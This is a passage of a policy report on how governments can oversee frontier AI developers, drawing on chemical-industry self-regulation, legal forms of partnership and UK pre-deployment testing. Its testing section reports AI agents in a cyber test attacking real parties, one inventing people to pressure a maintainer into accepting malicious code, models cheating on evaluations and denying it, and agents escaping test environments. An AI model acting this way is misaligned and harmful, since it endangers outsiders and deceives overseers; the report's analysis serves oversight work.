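A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and made it a condition of membership. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a result signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One board member called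 the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

King and Lenox tested whether this worked using the annual reports of toxic chemical releases that federal law requires from larger plants, whether or not they belong to any programme. The study covers 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

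A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the two researchers weighted each chemical by its danger. If a plant releases *e* pounds of a chemical and the law requires an emergency report for a spill of *r* pounds, the chemical adds *e*/*r* to the plant's total. The total for a plant is

E = e₁/r₁ + e₂/r₂ + e₃/r₃ + …

One pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, whose threshold is 5,000 pounds. They then predicted each plant's releases for that year, *E\**, from its size and branch of the industry, and measured the plant by the difference, *E* − *E\**. A positive number means the plant is dirtier than expected.

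On this measure, dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but this method relies entirely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members did not improve faster in either comparison. The industry's total toxic releases, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half. Non-members' improvement accelerated after 1990 while members' did not, perhaps because public pressure moved to the firms outside the programme. King and Lenox compare such membership to a "smoke screen" because it makes careless firms harder to tell from careful ones.

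Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier. The statistical models also explain only a small part of the differences in improvement between firms. Self-selection is a more serious problem. If firms join because they find it hard to reduce pollution, their slow progress may have nothing to do with the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for circumstances that push a company into Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to end up in the programme, even though the New Jersey cleanup has not made Louisiana's air cleaner. The study used 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms, from 1988 to 2001. Membership did not reduce pollution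 per worker, which the study used as a proxy for pollution per unit of output. In some of the models, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable plants. The average for all plants was falling by about 6 percent a year, so joining cancelled roughly a year's decline. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to the company's other plants, which may not always be true.

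The programme has a better record on accidents than on routine emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership improved safety. The likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and everyone hears about it, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours and are hard to notice. If so, companies need less outside pressure to prevent failures that would also hurt them.

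Outside checks did not clearly add to this. The association made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compared how accidents changed at member and non-member plants, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But certification may not change much about how a plant runs if failing it carries little penalty.

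### Environmental violations: firms that turned themselves in

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a more explicit bargain. Under its Audit Policy, it can reduce or waive some penalties for a company that finds a violation, reports it and commits to policing itself. The risk is that companies might report minor violations to avoid scrutiny from inspectors.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies improved both their compliance with the rules and their environmental performance after reporting themselves. Regulators had meanwhile moved enforcement effort away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was justified.

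In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found a narrower benefit. Facilities that had promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean past records. Companies also choose whether to report their own violations, so some of the improvement may reflect which companies came forward.

Short also studied what makes companies keep such promises, using data on hundreds of facilities under the Clean Air Act. Monitoring companies worked better than warning them, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Regulators therefore need to do more than sound tough, and they take a risk if they reward self-reporting by no longer monitoring.

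### Which conditions carry over to AI

The cases suggest that cooperative oversight works better when there is a credible penalty, the overseer has its own information, the whole industry shares losses, and outsiders can see the results. The table omits shared losses because they vary too much within each industry to summarize briefly.

| Case | Credible penalty? | Did the overseer have its own information? | Could outsiders see the results? | Result |
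|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX approval | In law, yes, but the FAA was reluctant to confront Boeing | Less and less as delegation grew | Hardly, before the crashes | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Nuclear plants | Yes, the NRC could shut a plant | Yes, from resident inspectors | INPO's grades stayed private | Much safer, in Rees's judgement |
| New York Fed | In law, yes, but supervisors deferred to banks | Yes, from examiners inside the banks | No | Weak supervision before the 2008 crisis |
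| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | No, companies graded themselves | Emissions yes, grades no | No gain on pollution, a gain on accidents |
| EPA self-reporting | Yes, with a discount for confessing | Yes, from inspections | Not tested here | Better compliance, clearest for firms with clean records |

The penalty may be the hardest condition to reproduce for AI, even if Congress writes one into law. When the NRC shut one nuclear plant, the country had about a hundred other reactors. The United States has only one maker of large airliners, and in September 2020 the House committee complained that the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable for knowingly delivering aircraft with a warning light that didn't work. Frontier AI looks more like the airliner industry than the nuclear one, because there are only a few developers and the government wants to use their products. Any serious penalty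 against one of them therefore becomes a political decision, which makes the smaller penalties in the middle of the enforcement pyramid more important. Competition law also limits how far developers can punish one another, as it did for the chemical companies.

Partnerships do better at giving officials their own information. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models themselves, so they do not have to accept a company's account. But a resident inspector can get to know a nuclear plant over years because the plant changes slowly, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. The MCAS redesign shows the danger of an agency examining one version and not hearing about the next. Suppose Larkfield gives the government its model in March, rewrites the hacking filter in April and releases the model in May. The government's test results then describe a filter that no customer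 will use. A partnership would need a rule about which changes the developer has to report. The rule should also cover doubts raised by the company's own staff, which Boeing's representatives had no duty to pass on.

With a small budget, CAISI will also be tempted to rely on tests that developers run themselves, just as the FAA turned to Boeing's employees because it had too few of its own. That may be fine for well-understood risks, but it would be a mistake for a new ability that only the developer's engineers understand, even though an understaffed agency most needs help with those cases.

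AI developers share the losses from one another's failures less fully than nuclear operators did. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members and that government regulation reduced competition between them. The owner of a reactor in Ohio gained nothing from a scandal at a reactor in Florida. AI developers are also few, but they compete fiercely for customers, staff and computing power, and one company's embarrassment may bring business to another. A disaster big enough to provoke strict rules for everyone would still hurt them all. The events of June 2026, when the administration held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest that this fear is realistic. But the administration has also tried to punish Anthropic alone, which gives its rivals less reason to think that what hurts one company will hurt them all.

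Industries have tended to discover their shared interest after a catastrophe, as nuclear power did when it formed INPO after Three Mile Island and the chemical industry did when it formed Responsible Care after Bhopal. Even then, companies may protect their common reputation more than the public. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that after a major crisis in the chemical industry, an accident at one firm did more harm to the others, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had formed Responsible Care. Members thus gained some protection from each other's mistakes while, according to King and Lenox, cutting pollution no faster than other firms. A joint safety body for AI could protect its members in the same way without making their models safer. In banking, the prospect of shared losses did not make banks police one another before 2008, when they suffered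 such losses on an enormous scale.

Public reporting worked in the chemical case because it was uniform. Every large plant reported the same chemicals in pounds each year, so two business professors, King and Lenox, could find a weakness that the industry's own reports had hidden. They argue that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", and warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of them. Developers test for different things in different ways, and dangerous abilities have no natural unit of measurement. Counts of incidents might come closest, but a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them and seem more dangerous than a careless rival. Researchers would therefore need to know how hard each company had looked.

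The aviation and banking cases also suggest that partnership works only if the agency's managers act on what their staff find. At both the FAA and the New York Fed, staff noticed problems but managers overruled them or toned down the findings, so more access would not have helped. CAISI's testers face a similar danger because of the centre's informal reporting line to the White House, where a warning could get lost even if the developer had cooperated fully.

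## Choosing the legal basis for a partnership

Whether anyone acts on a test result depends partly on the legal basis for the test. A government and a developer can choose among at least six legal forms: a public pledge, a memorandum of understanding, a framework under an executive order, a procurement contract, an industry self-regulatory body and a statute. Suppose Larkfield, a fictional developer, has agreed to let government testers examine each new model for 30 days before release. A rival then launches a similar model, and Larkfield wants to release its own immediately, without the testing. The risk Larkfield would take by doing so depends on the legal form of the agreement.

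| Form | What binds the developer | Who can leave | What a breach costs | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Its reputation, and consumer law if it misleads customers | Anyone, at any time | Embarrassment | Usually |
| Memorandum of understanding | Good faith, though some clauses, such as confidentiality, can be binding | Usually either side | The end of the cooperation | Sometimes |
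| Executive framework | Nothing, unless the order draws on an existing statute | The developer by staying away, the president by revoking the order | Loss of early advice and goodwill | The order, but not always the details |
| Procurement contract | Promises that a court can enforce | The US government fairly easily, the supplier rarely | Lost payments, damages, exclusion from future contracts | Seldom in full |
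| Self-regulatory body | The body's rules | Members, unless the law requires membership | Fines or expulsion | Usually the rules, seldom the findings |
| Statute | The law | Nobody who stays in the market | Fines or orders, if the statute provides for them | Yes |

The ranking is rough. A self-regulatory body that its members can quit is weaker than a good contract, and a statute achieves little if the agency in charge has no engineers.

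### Public pledges and the White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is more specific than most pledges. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control and auditing:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
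2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Companies have long checked their financial accounts in a similar way. The scheme has some merit because people other than the model's engineers have to examine the controls. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives officials access to a model or a copy of an audit. The Accord is therefore a promise of self-regulation that the companies made at the White House, and hardly a government partnership.

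The pledge also has no enforcer. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no penalties or timeline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign, so they have no obligations under it. Microsoft had accepted a testing agreement with CAISI in May, which shows that a company can let the government test its models and still refuse a general pledge.

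The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and committed to them in the meantime. People close to the Accord disagree about how much more is needed. Basu reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that if governments treat soft law (commitments that no court can enforce) as permanent, they could get a decade of voluntary promises with no enforceable accountability.

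A pledge can gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If Larkfield tells customers that an outside auditor has approved its controls, and no auditor has, the FTC may have a case. A case based on a vague promise to take safety seriously would be much weaker. A pledge should therefore contain statements that can turn out to be false, such as "an outside auditor will examine every new model before release, starting in March".

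### The standing of the Super Intelligence Force

Trump put the Super Intelligence Force in charge of carrying out the Accord. The force has no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

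The Force cannot compel developers to do anything, so they can refuse its requests for incident reports. But its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs, and a developer might well grant a voluntary request from someone who is investigating it. Ferguson, for example, had opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and he was present when the two companies signed the Accord.

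This could make the Force more effective than its lack of legal authority suggests, but the Force is still a poor basis for oversight. A statute would normally set out what an agency may demand, for what purpose, and how a company can appeal. With the Force, a developer has to guess what would happen if it refused, and the public cannot tell whether a company gave in because of a safety problem or an unrelated dispute.

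### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Such a memorandum records what the parties intend to do, usually without making it legally enforceable. The institute was to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two gaps in the agreements, which did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

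The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI partly closed the gap in coverage. They also provide for research and for testing after release. In its announcement, NIST tied the renegotiation of the older agreements to the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so a new administration can redirect the testing by changing these instructions.

The announcement summarises the agreements without reproducing them. It does not specify whether a company must submit every major model, how it can withdraw or what happens if it breaks the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it what changed between 2024 and 2026. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy researchers, describes current access as being at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement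 and one release at a time. If that is right, Larkfield could skip the 30 days without ending its agreement, by not offering this particular model.

A memorandum is still useful because lawyers can agree on one quickly, and engineers on both sides can try out kinds of access that a company would be afraid to promise in a binding contract. Keeping the terms secret is harder to justify, since they rarely contain dangerous technical details. Britain published its memorandum with Google DeepMind.

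### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An executive order is a president's instruction to the government. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president power over them. In his 2023 order, Biden used one such statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump instead asked developers to cooperate.

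The White House gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the cybersecurity agency CISA) lead this work. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

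The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. It is unclear whether this decision covers the threshold, the designation of models or both, because the phrase "such a determination" follows a mention of each. Either way, an intelligence agency makes the central judgement by a secret standard. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly. The standard also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

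The order then calls for a voluntary framework that would let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners would receive the model early to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such tools.

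The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose Larkfield plans to release its model to a group of banks on 1 June and to everyone on 1 July. Government access could begin as early as 2 May, but Larkfield would still comply with the order if it gave officials the model on 29 May, three days before the banks. If a developer has no trusted partners and releases its model directly to the public, the order gives no clear date to count back from.

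The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if an official leaked Larkfield's secrets, the company would have to rely on another law or a separate agreement with the government.

A third clause of the order, which may matter more, leaves untouched any authority that agencies already have under other laws. The June restrictions on Anthropic were export controls, which led the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety issues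 that officials had found. The administration was therefore able to use a different law to take a model off the market, even though it had just disclaimed any power to license AI models under its own order.

A developer that takes part therefore risks having officials restrict its model because of what it voluntarily reveals. The order allows for conditions on how the government uses what it receives, and a good agreement would spell them out. Full immunity would go too far, since the government must be able to act when it learns of a serious danger. One possible compromise is limited immunity, as in NASA's reporting scheme for pilots.

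The Congressional Research Service adds that the review will miss risks if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the time is too short. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers. Another weakness is that the order relies on existing budgets. A new president can also quickly rescind an executive order, as Trump did on 20 January 2025 with the AI order Biden signed in October 2023.

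### Procurement contracts

A contract gives the government terms it can enforce. An agency that pays for a model can require test results, notice of major changes and the right to inspect records. If the supplier breaks these terms, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or claim damages. A supplier that knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The government can also bar a company from future contracts.

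American agencies can usually end a contract "for convenience", without proving that the supplier did anything wrong, but the supplier has no similar right. The public can often find out how much the government spent but rarely sees the full terms, partly because companies can ask agencies to withhold commercial secrets.

A national security memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June 2026 shows how purchasing could support safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and requires the systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". These words mean little by themselves, but a contract could set a test for each and make payment depend on the result.

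The main limitation is that a contract protects the buyer. If Larkfield sells the government a specially secured version of its model, the contract may not affect the version everyone else uses. The threat of cancellation also depends on how much business Larkfield could lose. If skipping the tests brings Larkfield an extra $80 million in sales and its government contract earns it $20 million in profit, the threat will not stop it unless it also expects to lose much larger contracts later. A government that depends on the model may hesitate to cancel anyway. Officials can also use purchasing power for purposes other than safety, as in the dispute with Anthropic.

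### A self-regulatory body for AI

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is legally a private organisation, and the industry funds it. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine them or expel people from the business. Its power comes from federal law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

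Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and independent experts would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of offering a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all praised the idea, Claims Journal reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a similar proposal for a body that would report to the SEC. That proposal would have given both AI companies and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards.

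The proposal has not yet produced a regulator. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that a draft order had circulated inside the administration before it stalled. In October, Daws wrote that Clayton might permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation under the Super Intelligence Force. This body would have members before any law required them to join, which reverses the arrangement that makes FINRA work. Larkfield could therefore avoid the 30-day test by resigning. An executive order probably could not solve this, because the SEC's powers concern securities markets and seem unlikely to let it make AI developers join a testing body.

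The Council on Foreign Relations article considers the FINRA model reasonable but raises several problems. Evaluators may go easy on the companies that pay them, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA addresses this by having more public members than industry members on its board, though the public members may develop their own conflicts of interest. An AI body would also hold secrets that no financial regulator has to guard, and its early access to every leading model would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Allied governments might not accept standards from an American body that American companies fund.

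The article's remedy is to split up the work, with money from outside the industry paying for the people who define what counts as safe and the companies paying for shared testing equipment. This is sensible, but it does not remove the industry's influence altogether. As the article acknowledges, most of the expertise is now inside the companies, so the people writing the standards may be former employees or hope to work there next. Drawing on finance, Steele (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute's *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, takes the stricter view that such organisations can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The nuclear operators' reliance on a strong federal regulator supports this view.

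### The stalled bills in Congress

By September 2026, some senators wanted to go much further. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators from both parties were working on a draft that would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which would be a real drawback because some states already require developers to publish safety information and a new federal agency might need years before it could do its job well. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election.

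On the day the six companies signed the Accord, a Republican objection blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner would continue. One senator's objection is enough to stop a bill when its sponsor tries to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a normal vote, so the episode does not show that a majority opposed the bill. The timing also does not prove that the Accord caused the defeat, although a new promise of self-regulation gives opponents of a law an easy argument.

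Congress had still not acted by 2 December, when *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) urged it to take decisive action and not leave the matter to the states. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. OpenAI has offered one possible starting point, which it calls "reverse federalism". This means writing recent and pending state laws into a federal one, as Khan (2026) explains in her commentary on the company's blueprint.

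### The powers of the EU AI Office

The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act of 2024. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and sets extra duties for developers of the most powerful ones. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

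The Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to judge a developer's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface, or for access to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading information. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

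The duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge whether the AI Office will use its powers well.

The Act does not create a licence or require a 30-day government test before every release. Larkfield could therefore still launch quickly, but it would have to assess its model's risks first, and the AI Office could demand the results. If Larkfield's worldwide turnover were €2 billion, the largest possible fine would be €60 million. If breaking the rules earned it €80 million, the fine alone would not deter it, but the prospect of having to withdraw from a market of about 450 million people probably would.

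Developers and the Commission still cooperate under the Act. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that declines the White House Accord is exempt from it, but Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

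### Matching the form to the conditions

A public pledge makes sense when governments know roughly what they want but not yet how to measure it. It can bring in many companies within weeks, including some that would refuse closer cooperation. It suits practices that outsiders can observe, such as appointing an auditor or publishing a policy, because journalists and customers can notice a broken promise. It is a poor way to secure access to a model, since a company can withhold access without outsiders finding out.

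A memorandum is usually better for early technical work. When CAISI or its British counterpart wants to try a new kind of test, neither side knows what access the test will require, and a detailed contract could lock in the wrong terms. A memorandum's flexibility becomes a weakness once the tests are established and governments start to rely on them, because a company that refuses to submit a model can then leave officials unaware of a serious danger.

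An executive framework is most useful in an emergency, or when several agencies need to coordinate and share classified information. A president can set one up without waiting for Congress. The next president can remove it just as fast, so developers and agencies have less reason to invest in it for the long term. Where an existing statute allows it, an executive order should at least require that serious dangers be reported.

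Contracts work well for risks to the government itself, for example when a military agency needs to know that a model will follow instructions. They can also set a standard that other customers copy. To limit abuse, the safety conditions should be public and the same for every supplier.

The case for an industry body is strongest where government pay is too low to attract good testers and developers are willing to fund common tools. But the body needs compulsory membership and a public regulator that can overrule it. Without them, the companies that most need checking are the most likely to leave.

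A statute is necessary when a failure could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk and when at least one important developer might refuse to cooperate. The statute can require developers to provide access and be truthful, and set a range of penalties for violations. It can let the agency choose the technical methods and leave any extra help to memoranda.

If no statute is likely, as in the United States at the end of 2026, officials can still strengthen a memorandum by publishing its terms and requiring a company to give 90 days' notice before it leaves. That is long enough to cover a 30-day test of a model already close to release. Officials can also reserve the right to announce that a developer has declined to submit a model, so that even though Larkfield could still skip the test, its customers would know.

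## Arranging government access and testing models

Even a well-drafted agreement leaves most decisions about the test to officials and engineers, who must choose which dangers to look for, which version of the model to examine and what to do with the results. The developer has some control over each choice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the procedure in unusual detail in October 2024, after its first pre-deployment tests. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also warned that the science was not mature enough for a test to certify a model as safe.

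### Agreeing the risks to test

The institute concentrates on risks that could do the most harm and that government knows something about: chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, AI agents that act without supervision, manipulation of people, and weak safeguards. For each risk, its staff work out how an ability could lead to real damage, then design tasks that follow those steps. Tests for misuse by a malicious amateur should use requests that an amateur would write. A poor score on one hacking skill is weak evidence about the others, because models' scores vary widely between skills.

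Before receiving a model, AISI writes down its methods, scoring rules and a draft of the report. Medical researchers do something similar before a trial, so that they can't change the criteria for success after seeing the results. In 2024 the institute was still working out which results should count as dangerous.

A developer can undermine the test at this stage because it knows its model better than the officials do. Larkfield might agree to a long series of biological tests because its model is poor at biology, and leave only an afternoon for testing the network attacks that worry its own engineers. Officials can guard against this by asking for the company's internal results before they fix the agenda, and by keeping some time for tests that the company has not approved. Governments can also set too narrow an agenda, as the White House did by limiting its framework to hacking, although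 CAISI's work with OpenAI has included chemical and biological risks.

### Supplying the model

The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests. Testing only that version shows how well the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. AISI therefore also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to assist with any request. It wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a particular task.

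| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary user can get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| Safeguards that testers can switch off one by one | Which safeguard does the work and which is weak | Abilities that the model's own refusals still hide |
| A helpful-only version | The model's underlying abilities | How well the real product is protected |
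| Fine-tuning | What a well-funded attacker could add with more training | Whether anyone outside could get that far |
| Filter scores, design documents and the model's written reasoning | Why an attack works, and where to look next | How long an attacker without this help would need |

In 2025 the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave government testers generous access to their models. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. OpenAI built special configurations for the British team as the team's results came in.

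But the companies decided how much to show, and a small omission can limit what testers learn. When the institute studied in July 2026 whether models think about cheating before they cheat, it had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

The developer also chooses when to hand over the model. To gain time, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" that resembles the final version. That would help, but at the time nobody had worked out how similar the two must be. A proxy is probably good enough for measuring knowledge of chemistry, which should change little in the last few weeks of development, but much less reliable for testing a filter that engineers are still rewriting.

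### Securing the test environment

Testers handle companies' trade secrets, instructions for breaking protections, and models without safeguards. AISI limits access to each to named staff who need it, and uses code names for the companies and the individual tests.

The tests need protection from the developer too. If the model runs on Larkfield's computers, Larkfield could record the government's questions and train its filter to block exactly those. It might do this by accident if it feeds all its logs into the next round of training. The institute therefore wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests.

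Testers can also endanger outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed strange traffic leaving a cyber test on 28 July 2026. Staff had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. They had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

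Mistakes in the set-up contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no one was monitoring the runs live. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

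After such an episode, a developer can reasonably ask how secure the government's laboratory is before handing over an unprotected model, but it can also use security as an excuse to hand over nothing. Agreeing on a written security standard before the model is ready would make it easier to tell a reasonable concern from an excuse.

### Running the tests

In 2024 the institute was piloting a system in which worrying results from quick tests lead to slower and more thorough ones.

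| Level | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks | A few days of testing, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Staff also try by hand to draw out abilities and invent new attacks | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Experts probe the model at length, and volunteers may attempt tasks with and without its help | Several weeks |

Testing a model at all three levels in turn could take seven weeks if the last level takes three, which is longer than the 30 days that the American executive order allows for. A developer that sets the launch date can therefore rule out the most thorough tests without refusing any of them. If Larkfield delivers its model ten days before launch, officials will have time for little more than the light tests.

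When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, the model passed an average of 71.4 percent of the expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for the older GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. The simulations lacked some of the defences of a real network, so success in them does not mean that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

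Scores also depend on how much computing power the model can use during testing. In 2026 AISI found that agents achieved different results when it raised the usual limits. A developer that gives testers a small usage allowance can therefore make its model look less capable than it will be for a customer who can pay for more.

Models can cheat on tests, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test, and successful cheating makes them look better at hacking than they are. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one British study tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs. AISI checks the records of its published tests for cheating by hand, and believes that none has inflated its published results. Asking the models whether they cheated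 can't replace these checks, because they did not reliably admit it. The manual checks take time, which is another reason that late delivery weakens a test.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose officials send Larkfield's model 300 hacking requests and its filter blocks every one. Let *p* be the share of such requests that would get through in the long run. The chance of 300 blocked requests in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* clean trials, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5 percent:

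(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 trials the limit is 3/300, or 1 percent. If the true failure rate were any higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here. With a million uses a day, a 1 percent failure rate would let 10,000 requests through.

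| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | up to 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | up to 1,000 |
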